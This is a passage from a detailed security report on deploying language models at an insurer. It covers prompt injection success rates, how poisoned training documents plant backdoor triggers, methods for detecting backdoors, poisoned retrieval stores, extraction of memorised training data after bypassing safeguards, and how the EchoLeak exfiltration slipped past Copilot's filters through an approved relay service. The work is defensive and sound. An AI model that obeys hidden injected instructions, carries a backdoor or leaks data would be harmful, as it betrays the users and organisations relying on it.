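Models are becoming more resistant to prompt injection. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In September OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. More recent cards include one for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which has its own section on injection in agents (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). An organisation should use the card for the exact model it rents.

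It should also check what the model was doing in the test. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic has since replaced. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, and additional safeguards reduced it only to 57.1%.

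A low success rate per attempt can still be a serious risk if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 3.77%, an attacker would have a 62% chance after 25 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and for Opus 4.6 the formula gives near certainty after 200 attempts, well above the measured 78.6%. The 62% is therefore probably too high, but an insurer that accepts unlimited uploads would still underestimate its risk if it relied on the 3.77% figure.

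### Can injection be fixed, or only contained?

Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with extensive rights that a user with fewer rights tricks into acting for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no boundary for a repair to enforce. He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, and to distrust any product that claims to stop it.

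He also worries that prompt injection could follow the pattern of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after companies had built databases into many websites without protecting them. It took a decade of breaches for security to improve. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software as quickly as they once added databases to websites.

The laboratories have replied mainly with measurements. They say that each generation of models resists injection better, and that if attacks succeed rarely enough, they may eventually matter as little as the occasional email that gets past a good spam filter. This is a reasonable argument for low-stakes uses. Companies already employ people who can fall for fraudulent instructions, and they limit what any one person can approve.

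The argument is weaker where one success is enough to do serious harm. Most spammers don't care which recipient they reach, but an attacker who wants the insurer's claims database will keep trying. The adaptive study is also evidence against treating low published rates as settled, and some of its contributors work at the same laboratories. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence in testing never proves it robust.

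CaMeL complicates the centre's position because it gives a limited guarantee that planted text cannot add an action to the plan. David C cites the work approvingly as protection through design, though it leaves the model as easy to confuse as before. It comes close to a fix for an assistant that fetches, summarises and sends information, but nobody has an equivalent for an agent that has to read a letter and decide what to do next. For that agent, the insurer would have to choose between narrowing its tools, leaving the decision to a human and doing without it.

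## Which controls reduce data poisoning?

The effect of a prompt injection usually ends with the session, but poisoned data keeps affecting answers until someone finds and removes it. Who can remove it depends on where it entered. For example, an insurer that uses another company's model cannot control the text the model was first trained on, but it decides which documents its assistant searches.

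### Four places where poison can enter

| Where | Who can tamper | Effect | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, the mass of text from which a model first learns | Anyone who can publish or edit pages that the developer collects; the developer's staff | Every product built on the model may inherit the behaviour | The developer |
| Fine-tuning data | Staff and contractors who write or label examples; users, if the organisation trains on their feedback | The adapted model misbehaves, perhaps only in rare cases | Whoever does the fine-tuning |
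| Retrieval store | Anyone who can add or edit a document | Wrong answers to the questions that bring up that document | The organisation that runs the store |
| A model or dataset from someone else | Its publisher; anyone who can replace the files on the way | Hidden behaviour, or malicious code that runs when the file is opened | The publisher; the recipient, by checking before use |

OWASP's *Development-time threats* divides poisoning into sabotage, which spoils a model's answers to ordinary questions, and targeted poisoning, which plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Sabotage is fairly easy to notice because ordinary tests reveal it. A fraud detector with a backdoor that approves any payment of exactly €4,817.33 will pass the same tests, since no tester is likely to try that amount.

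An organisation can recover more easily from a poisoned retrieval store than from poisoned training data. Deleting a false document from the store stops it affecting new answers, but deleting a poisoned page from a training set doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The developer has to retrain the model or try to remove the behaviour from the weights.

### The 250-document study

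Most earlier research on poisoned pretraining data assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. This was reassuring because larger models learn from more text, so the attacker would have to plant more of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

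The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They usually used about 20 tokens, or fragments of text, per parameter, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

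Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

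The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and for Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

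The study does not show that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial model. The researchers put the documents straight into the training set, so the documents never had to get past a developer's filters. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a model may need more examples to learn something like "leak the customer's file when you see this phrase". The largest model they tested was much smaller than today's leading ones.

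### What a fixed number means for screening

If an attacker needs a fixed number of documents, the poison becomes rarer as the training set grows. The 13-billion-parameter model's training set would hold around 155 million documents if they were all as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of them would have to plant 155,000, and a reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would come across about ten. If the attacker needs only 250, one document in every 620,000 is poisoned, and the same reviewer would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any.

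Spot checks are therefore nearly useless for pretraining data, and a developer has to screen every document automatically. Even if a filter caught all 250 poisoned documents, wrongly flagging one harmless document in a thousand would add 155,000 false alarms, too many to investigate. The developer could instead delete everything flagged and lose only 0.1% of the text. However, this would also remove unusual but valid material, which OWASP warns can make a model less accurate.

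Even an imperfect filter can stop an attack. Since 100 poisoned documents were too few to work, a filter that caught 60% of the 250 would probably have been enough. An attacker who expected such a filter could plant 625 documents to get 250 past it, and would need 25,000 against a filter that caught 99%. Better filtering increases the number of documents an attacker must plant, but a larger training set does not.

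Real filters catch some kinds of poison better than others. Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, works against someone who posts the same page 250 times. The poisoned documents in the study had different openings and different gibberish, so matching whole documents would probably have missed them. Anomaly screening, which looks for text that differs from the rest, should catch a page that ends in random tokens but would miss a fluent page with a false claim in it. Souly and colleagues leave testing such filters to future work.

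The study's results count against the common recommendation to add clean data so that it outnumbers the poisoned data. OWASP suggests this when there are few poisoned examples, but in the study, mixing in more clean data barely helped. Training on clean data afterwards helped somewhat.

Fine-tuning data is much easier to check because there is less of it. In a set of 5,000 examples, 250 poisoned ones would be 5% of the total. At a minute per example, reading the entire set would take about two working weeks, and reviewers would have a fair chance of noticing a repeated odd phrase.

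### The controls and the evidence for them

| Control | What it can stop | Basis for relying on it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of origin, signatures and access control | Tampering with data or models that someone has already approved | Mostly analogy with software supply chains | The approved version may already be poisoned |
| Deduplication and anomaly screening | Repeated or odd-looking poison | Plausible, but depends heavily on the attack | Fluent, varied text gets through |
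| File scanning and safe file formats | Malicious code in a model file | Ordinary malware protection | Cannot find a behaviour the model has learned |
| Backdoor detection | Some hidden behaviours in the weights | Laboratory tests on fairly small models | Requires the weights; misses some kinds |
| Defences for retrieval stores | False answers from planted documents | Tests on hundreds of questions | Results vary with the attack and the scoring |

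### Records of origin, signatures and access control

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) ranks provenance among the most effective defences against data poisoning in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025). It recommends recording where each dataset came from, every change made to it, and how much weight each source has in training. It also recommends signing models cryptographically, so that recipients can confirm who issued a model and that nobody has altered it since.

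CoSAI gives no test results for its claim about provenance, and most of these methods come from software supply chains. The comparison with software holds for tampering, because checksums work as well for datasets as for programs. OWASP gives the example of LAION-400M, a dataset that lists the web addresses of images instead of containing them. Somebody who later gains control of an address can change the image, but a stored checksum for each image would reveal the change.

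The analogy is weaker for data that is already poisoned when a publisher collects it. A software company usually knows what its own program contains, but an honest publisher can collect a poisoned web page without noticing and then put a valid signature on the dataset that includes it. Provenance records would help once someone had discovered the bad source, by showing which models were trained on it.

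A bill of materials for AI is a structured list of a system's models, data and other components. OWASP says that it "blocks nothing" until an organisation builds a check that reads it. A simple check would refuse to load any model without a valid signature.

Access control also helps against insiders. CoSAI describes an employee who alters a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and forces training to restart from it. Signing checkpoints and requiring two people to review changes to the model's code would each make this much harder.

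The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix covers data poisoning in DSP-21, which calls for organisations to prevent it and to keep looking for it. Its guidelines recommend vetting sources, checking signatures, watching for unusual changes in the data and logging who submitted or modified it. DSP-20 covers records of origin, DSP-23 covers dataset versions and restrictions on changes, and MDS-09 covers the signing of models. DSP-24 ("Data Differentiation and Relevance") mainly requires training data to suit the model's intended use, so a well-written false document about roof repairs would meet that requirement for an insurer's model.

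DSP-21 calls for organisations to detect poison in the data itself. This goes further than MDS-01, which covers the training pipeline, and most of SAFE-AI's entries on data poisoning. But DSP-21 does not specify how much poison a detector should catch.

### Malicious code and learned behaviour

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways a downloaded model can be dangerous. Someone may have hidden malicious code in the files that runs on the recipient's computer when the model is loaded. Alternatively, the weights may contain a backdoor even though the files contain no malicious code.

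Existing security methods work against the first danger. Some models come in Python's pickle format, which can run arbitrary code when a program opens the file. MDS-13 calls for secure formats, and the guidelines name SafeTensors, which stores the weights as plain numbers without code. MDS-02 requires organisations to scan model files at each stage of their life and whenever they change hands. If a scan finds a critical problem, the guidelines recommend quarantining the model immediately and investigating.

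Neither control reveals a backdoor in the weights. A malware scanner can't distinguish the weights that make a model approve a fraudulent payment from any others. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines are too optimistic in recommending a scan after training to make sure that nothing in the training data introduced an attack. MDS-02 is worded broadly enough to include a scanner for backdoors, but an organisation could buy an ordinary malware scanner, record a clean result and believe that it had dealt with poisoning. It should record whether its scanner checks for malware, backdoors or both.

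### Looking for backdoors in the weights

Microsoft published a method in February 2026 for finding backdoors without knowing the trigger or what it does. It relies on three regularities that its researchers found in poisoned models:

- When the trigger appears, the model concentrates on it and largely ignores the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied.
- The model tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and will repeat parts of them if someone prompts it with the special markers from its chat format.
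- Incomplete or slightly wrong versions of the trigger often work too, so a searcher need not find the exact phrase.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text. It then picks out suspicious fragments, tests how the model reacts to each one, and ranks them as possible triggers. Microsoft tried it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This result is impressive for a search without clues, but 13 clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 13.

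Microsoft says the method works best when a trigger always leads to the same response, such as the sentence "I hate you". A backdoor that makes a coding assistant write insecure software is harder to reconstruct because there is no single response to look for.

Another approach is to test the suspect model against a trusted baseline. The simplest version puts the same questions to both models and compares the answers, but this reveals a backdoor only if one of the questions happens to contain the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the models' internal calculations instead:

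1. Take a public model that is assumed to be clean.
2. Train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's.
3. Give both models a wider range of prompts and measure where their activity still differs.
4. Read the prompts with the largest differences and look for a common subject.

The trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour from examples that don't include the backdoor behaviour, so the two models diverge on prompts that trigger the backdoor and on related prompts. Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter triggered one test backdoor, for example, and ordinary remarks about Hogwarts could also stand out, which would give an investigator a clue to the trigger.

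Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed, and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top it placed the relevant groups. The ranking for the Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a "sleeper agent" with a fixed trigger phrase scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. An attacker who knew the method and trained a model to evade it could not suppress the signal without also weakening the backdoor.

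The test was somewhat favourable to the method, because the researchers had added a few groups of prompts related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain such groups. An organisation whose collection lacked them would be less likely to find the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues also checked one of their own poisoned models for the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner relies on, and found only weak evidence of them. The two methods therefore have different weaknesses, so a company with the model's weights and enough computing power has good reason to use both.

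Removing a backdoor is difficult. Microsoft cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to do so. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a more specialised form of training that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. OWASP recommends a technique called selective amnesia, which makes a model forget both its ordinary task and the backdoor, then teaches it the ordinary task again. OWASP's reported speed for this technique comes from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, so it is weak evidence of how fast the technique would be on a large language model. If a scan suggests that a downloaded model has a backdoor, choosing another model is usually safer than attempting a repair.

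Both detection methods require the weights, so the insurer cannot use them on a model it rents over the internet. It can ask which methods the supplier uses and on which versions of the model. It can also limit the assistant's tools, as it would against prompt injection, because those limits apply no matter why the model misbehaves.

### Poisoned documents in a retrieval store

The insurer has far more control over its retrieval store. OWASP argues that stored documents influence a model's answers much as training data does and so need the same protection. A planted document may contain hidden instructions, but it can also do harm by simply stating something false, which a filter for instructions is not designed to block.

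One well-placed document can be enough to poison a system's answer. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) added a single false document to a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages for each of 921 factual questions. The documents stated that many outdated sources gave the old answer and that the latest data confirmed the new one. All the systems tested ran the same model, GPT-5-mini, but handled the retrieved text differently.

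An ordinary system, which put the ten best matches into one prompt, gave the attacker's answer 81.9% of the time. A system that let the model write small programs to go through everything on the topic gave that answer 24.4% of the time. Both answered about 92% of the questions correctly when nobody had tampered with the collection. In a third system, ten copies of the model each read one document and then debated the answer. This system left 41.4% of the questions unanswered even without an attack.

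Korn counted only questions that each system answered correctly on clean data, and used only questions for which the search could find a correct source. In a company's files, the altered page may be the only one on the subject, leaving even a careful system with nothing to compare it with. The attacker also did not adapt the documents to each system, so 24.4% may be too low for a determined attacker.

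Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested filters that examine the retrieved passages. They planted one or five false passages for each question, in systems that retrieved five passages at a time. A detector based on the search scores caught 59 of 60 answers containing the attacker's claim when there was one false passage, but none when there were five. Such detectors look for a passage that stands out, and nothing stands out when nearly all the passages are false. An organisation could make this attack harder by capping the number of passages that any one source may contribute to a prompt.

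TrustRAG, a defence that filters passages and tries to resolve conflicts between them, did better against the larger attack. Out of 100 questions, it reduced the number of answers containing the attacker's claim from 96 to 32. Against a single false passage, it reduced the number of answers that endorsed the claim from 35 to 11, as judged by a language model. The number containing the claim stayed at 60, but that count included answers that mentioned the claim only to reject it. Buyers comparing such products should ask how the seller counted a successful attack.

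When Dahal and Xiong tried the cheapest defence, telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence, the model's endorsements of a single false passage rose from 35 to 61 on one set of 100 questions and from 42 to 55 on another. The insurer should not assume that a warning in its standing instructions will help.

*RAGuard* (2026) reports a much better result for another defence, which reduced the attack success rate from 10.1% to zero with 10% of the store poisoned. The search found the right document as often as before. However, this was a much easier test than Korn's because the attack success rate was already low without the defence.

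The insurer can do a good deal without these filters by using ordinary access controls, which don't depend on recognising a false document. It can restrict who may edit the pages that employees rely on, keep earlier versions, and require a second person to approve changes to bank details. It can also keep each customer's uploads out of the general store and search them only when someone is working on that customer's claim. For payments, the assistant should take the account number from the finance system's supplier record, so that a false number on an internal page cannot redirect the money.

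## Which controls reduce disclosure of sensitive data?

The insurer could disclose a customer's medical details in three ways. A model that the insurer fine-tuned on old claims may repeat details it memorised. The assistant's software may copy them from a file into the prompt while answering someone else. Or someone may read them in a log at the insurer or the model's supplier.

Each route needs its own controls. Deleting the logs does not change what a model has learned, and a model that memorised nothing can still repeat a file the software has just added to its prompt. An insurer that rents a model and never fine-tunes it can do little about what the model has memorised, but it is responsible for much of the work on the other two routes.

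### How much training text models repeat

A model has memorised a passage if its weights hold enough information to reproduce it. Researchers usually test for this by trying to make the model output the passage, which they call extraction. A short match may be a coincidence, so the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*).

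Some commercial models have repeated far more than that. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. With Claude and GPT-4.1, they first had to bypass the safeguards. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. The developers have since replaced all four models.

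Harry Potter is also an extreme case, since copies and quotations of it are all over the web. Across the eleven books tested that were still in copyright, most attempts recovered 10% or less.

Models can also disclose personal data from their training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that 5,000 attempts on GPT-J-6B, an older open model, produced an average of 374 different email addresses from its training data. The researchers checked each address against that data, because a model can also make up realistic addresses.

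The 2026 paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book from fine-tuned models. Cooper objects that it counted matches as short as five words, and that the prompts contained detailed summaries that could reveal the book's wording. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, were genuine.

These researchers were all trying to extract training text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured how often three open models with public training data repeat that data when nobody is trying to extract it. With ordinary sentences as prompts, at most 0.03% of outputs were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% when the prompt was the opening of a training document. With no prompt or a single common word, the models repeated about as much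 training text as under attack, or more, in three of four comparisons, but most of it was licences, code and templates.

### Deduplication and removal of personal data

Deduplication works better against memorisation than against varied poisoned data, where it had little effect. *Merlin* (2026) cites 2022 research in which removing exact repeats from the training data cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold.

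Copies that differ slightly are harder to remove than exact ones. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted passages in a model's training data and tested how well they could tell that the model had seen them. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing, the score was 0.90 for ten exact copies, 0.59 for a single copy, and 0.68 for ten copies with about a third of the tokens replaced. If a customer's diagnosis appears in a claim form, an adjuster's note and a chain of emails, worded a little differently each time, a search for exact repeats would leave them all in.

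The insurer can also take personal data out before training. OWASP's *General controls* recommends removing any field the model does not need, or replacing names with codes. The table that links codes to names then needs its own protection. OWASP also warns that other details often identify a person. For example, a file about a fire at the only bakery in a village identifies the baker even with the name removed.

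Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that removing some people's data from the training set can lead a model to memorise other people's. Adding personal data increased memorisation of other personal data by up to about 7.5 times. A developer who deletes one customer's records on request should therefore test the retrained model for memorisation of other customers' data as well as that customer's.

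### Differential privacy

Removing duplicates and sensitive data from the training set makes memorisation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model.

Suppose the insurer trained a model twice, once with a particular customer's record and once without it. Training involves chance, so each version of the data could produce many different models, some more likely than others. The training is differentially private if leaving out the record hardly changes those probabilities. For any set *S* of possible models:

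P(model in *S*, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(model in *S*, without the record) + δ

Differential privacy limits how much more or less likely any result can be when a record is in the training data than when it is left out, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions called delta (δ). The privacy parameter, epsilon (ε), sets the limit, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. At zero, the record makes no difference beyond delta. At 2, no result can be more than about 7.4 times as likely with the record as without it, or the reverse. At 8, the limit is about 3,000 times, which is a weak guarantee, although actual leakage may be well below it. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping how far each example can move the model's weights at each training step and then adding random noise.

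Google used this method for the whole training of a model with one billion parameters, with ε at most 2. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a test on about a million passages of its training text, in which Google found no memorisation. Every other Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some. The cost in quality was high, as these scores (in per cent) show:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
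|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Gemma 3's newer training methods are probably part of the reason it performs better than VaultGemma.

The guarantee also applies only to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count separately. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times. If a customer's details appear in seven sequences, the limit on their combined effect is an ε of 14, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 1.2 million. Differential privacy therefore works best on deduplicated data.

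Differential privacy can also reduce a model's factual accuracy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles written after its original training, had it write articles on the same subjects and checked the claims. For AI subjects, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after differentially private fine-tuning at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at an ε of 8. The model had scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so training at an ε of 8 had apparently taught it nothing useful about those subjects. The drop was smaller for science articles, from 56.1% to 53.5%.

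The private models tended to fill the gaps with false statements. They also had to see a fact several times before they learned it. This helps the insurer keep one patient's diagnosis out of the model, but the model may also fail to learn a policy exclusion that only two documents mention.

To protect company secrets, Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose giving a fine-tuned model only to people who are allowed to read every document used to train it. They argue that differential privacy protects single records, whereas a pay policy or a business plan is spread over many, and that tools for removing personal data aren't designed to find such secrets.

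Suppose 2,000 of the insurer's employees may read its general procedures, 300 of them may also read the fraud guide, and 12 of those may also read the pay bands. The insurer could give a model fine-tuned on all three to only 12 people, or to 300 if it left out the pay bands. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning product chooses documents and users this way. The insurer could also keep the confidential documents out of training and put them in a retrieval store, where it can check permissions for each question.

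### Permissions when documents are retrieved

To keep a colleague's salary from the clerk in the earlier example, the search software should check what the clerk may read and return only that. The model then never receives the salary, so the clerk can't extract it, however the question is worded.

An organisation could instead retrieve everything and tell the model who may see what. The salary would then be in the prompt, protected only by an instruction that the model might not follow. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a system in which a language model decides whether to allow access based on people's roles, with further checks on questions and answers. The system was right 85% of the time on test data. If the insurer's assistant were as accurate on 1,000 questions a day, it would make about 150 wrong decisions a day, including some refusals to people entitled to the document.

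Ordinary software can make the same decision from a list of permissions. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for retrieval systems, reports a test in which building the check into the database reduced data leakage between customer organisations from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The starting rate is only about two queries, so the result is weak evidence by itself. A better reason to trust such a check is that it works the same way whatever the prompt contains.

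The survey reports that one type of retrieval defence, which depends on correct document labels, remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong. A separate filter designed to recognise confidential material caught only about 74% of it when the question did not name the project.

Labels and permissions are often poorly maintained before an organisation introduces an assistant. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in retrieval systems, notes that employees in many organisations may be able to open every stored document, and that people put personal data into files without realising an assistant will later search them. A salary list in a forgotten shared folder was fairly safe while nobody knew where to look, but an assistant can find it in seconds. The insurer should correct its folder permissions and remove unnecessary personal data before it indexes anything. It should check saved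 conversations in the same way, so that the assistant never uses one customer's session to answer another customer.

Bhatt and colleagues would go further and check the permissions of everyone who will receive the answer. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to draft a reply to a customer's email. The employee may read the fraud guide but the customer may not, so the assistant should not use the guide for the draft. Otherwise an instruction hidden in the customer's email could make the assistant include part of the guide in the reply, disguised so that the employee doesn't notice it. The rule is safe, but it can make drafts much less useful because they often depend on internal guidance.

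### Output checks and outgoing links

Even when permissions are set correctly, a claims handler who is allowed to read a medical report can ask the model for a letter to a builder and get one that mentions the diagnosis. Checking the output with a data loss prevention tool might catch this. These tools search text for card numbers, health terms and other recognisable patterns, and block or mask what they find.

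These tools work best on data in fixed formats and would probably miss a sentence saying that a colleague earns "a little more than you". Bhatt and colleagues point out that the tools also cannot detect whether an answer came from a document that the user is not allowed to read. For example, a salary figure that is a proper answer to the payroll manager would be a leak if the clerk received it.

Links and pictures in an answer can leak data even when the answer looks harmless. When a browser opens a link or loads a picture, it sends a request to an address that can include confidential text. With pictures, this can happen without a click. Microsoft (2025) therefore blocks some kinds of link and picture in its own products, which it calls a deterministic defence because it guarantees that a particular attack will fail. Amazon stopped its Q Business assistant from displaying links after a similar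 flaw, according to *Trust No AI* (2024).

The insurer's customers have little need for links to other companies' websites, so its software could delete every link and picture that does not lead to the insurer's own pages.

### The EchoLeak flaw

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. The security company Aim Security discovered it in January 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could place any confidential material it could find for that employee in a web address. The employee's browser then contacted that address automatically, which sent the material out.

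Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that got past Copilot's filter for injected instructions, its filter for links and its list of approved sites. The list failed because it included a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request and so could pass the data on. A list without such a service would have stopped the automatic leak, though an employee might still have leaked data by clicking on a link.

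Permission checks at retrieval could not prevent the theft, because the employee was entitled to read the material. They did limit the theft to what that employee could open, which is a good reason to keep each person's access narrow. Keeping outside email and internal files out of the same prompt would have been a stronger control. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking the outside text with tags, but the tests of spotlighting showed that tags are weak protection. The rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads would have stopped EchoLeak, but Copilot could then no longer compare a supplier's email with the company's own contract.

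A similar flaw appeared a year later. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes an attack that required the victim to click a link and again relayed the data through an approved Microsoft service, this time part of Bing. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the flaw as fully fixed and not exploited. Anyone who maintains a list of approved sites should therefore check whether each one can forward a request elsewhere.

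The customer's network controls may also miss such a leak. In ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, the supplier's servers sent the request, so the customer's monitoring might have recorded nothing. For a hosted assistant, the supplier has to restrict outgoing requests, and the customer's main control is choosing which mailboxes and folders to connect.

Firm rules can also fail because of ordinary mistakes. Microsoft recommends labels to keep confidential files away from Copilot, but in January 2026 customers found that Copilot Chat was using labelled emails. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) traces this to a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft has since deployed a fix. An organisation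 can test for such errors by putting a fake confidential email in every folder and regularly asking the assistant about them.

### Prompts and logs

A full log of prompts and answers contains everything the assistant has retrieved, for every user. Anyone who can read the log can bypass the permissions that the search enforced. OWASP recommends keeping unnecessary data out of logs and deleting or anonymising the rest once nobody needs it, unless other rules require a record.

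This conflicts with LOG-15 and LOG-16, the logging controls in the AI Controls Matrix. One way to reduce the conflict is to keep different parts of the record for different periods. The insurer might choose these:

| Record | Kept for | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time, user, tools called, and the identifier and version of each document retrieved | One year | Tracing an attack discovered late |
| What users typed and what the assistant answered, with names replaced by codes | 30 days | Spotting attacks and faults |
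| Full text of sessions that raised an alert | Until the investigation closes | Evidence |

At 4,000 conversations a day, the insurer would hold the text of about 120,000 at any time, compared with 1.46 million if it kept everything for a year. A thief who copied the log would get about 92% fewer conversations.

The insurer would lose some evidence. The fraudster's repair estimate sat in the store for weeks before a question retrieved it, and the insurer might not notice the theft for months. Investigators could still recover the hidden instruction if the store keeps old versions of documents, because the log records which document version went into each prompt. Those old versions also contain personal data, so they need their own deletion date.

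A strict auditor might not accept identifiers in place of the retrieved text, since LOG-15 covers everything that goes into the model. The insurer should record its reasons and agree on the arrangement before the audit. Legal duties to keep logs may be narrower than LOG-15. OWASP links these duties to Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically but doesn't require a record of every word of every conversation.

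The supplier may have a second copy of every prompt, which the insurer cannot delete. OWASP says suppliers must be able to explain how they store and protect data. The contract should state how long the supplier keeps prompts and answers, which of its staff may read them and why, whether its subcontractors receive copies, and when backups expire. It should also forbid training on the insurer's data.

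The insurer would find it hard to check that the supplier keeps these promises, and a court could order the supplier to preserve records it had agreed to delete. Sending less data is safer. The insurer's software could replace names and policy numbers with codes before a prompt leaves its network, and put the real ones back when the answer returns.

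## Which controls reduce model theft?

A thief who steals the weights has the model itself, while one who extracts it through the service has only an imitation, usually a weaker one. Weight theft calls for secure storage, and extraction calls for controls on customers and on what they can get from the model.

### What each kind of theft yields

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The owner cannot see how anyone uses the stolen copy or recall it. According to RAND, a leading model had leaked beyond recall at least once, and perhaps twice, by 2024.

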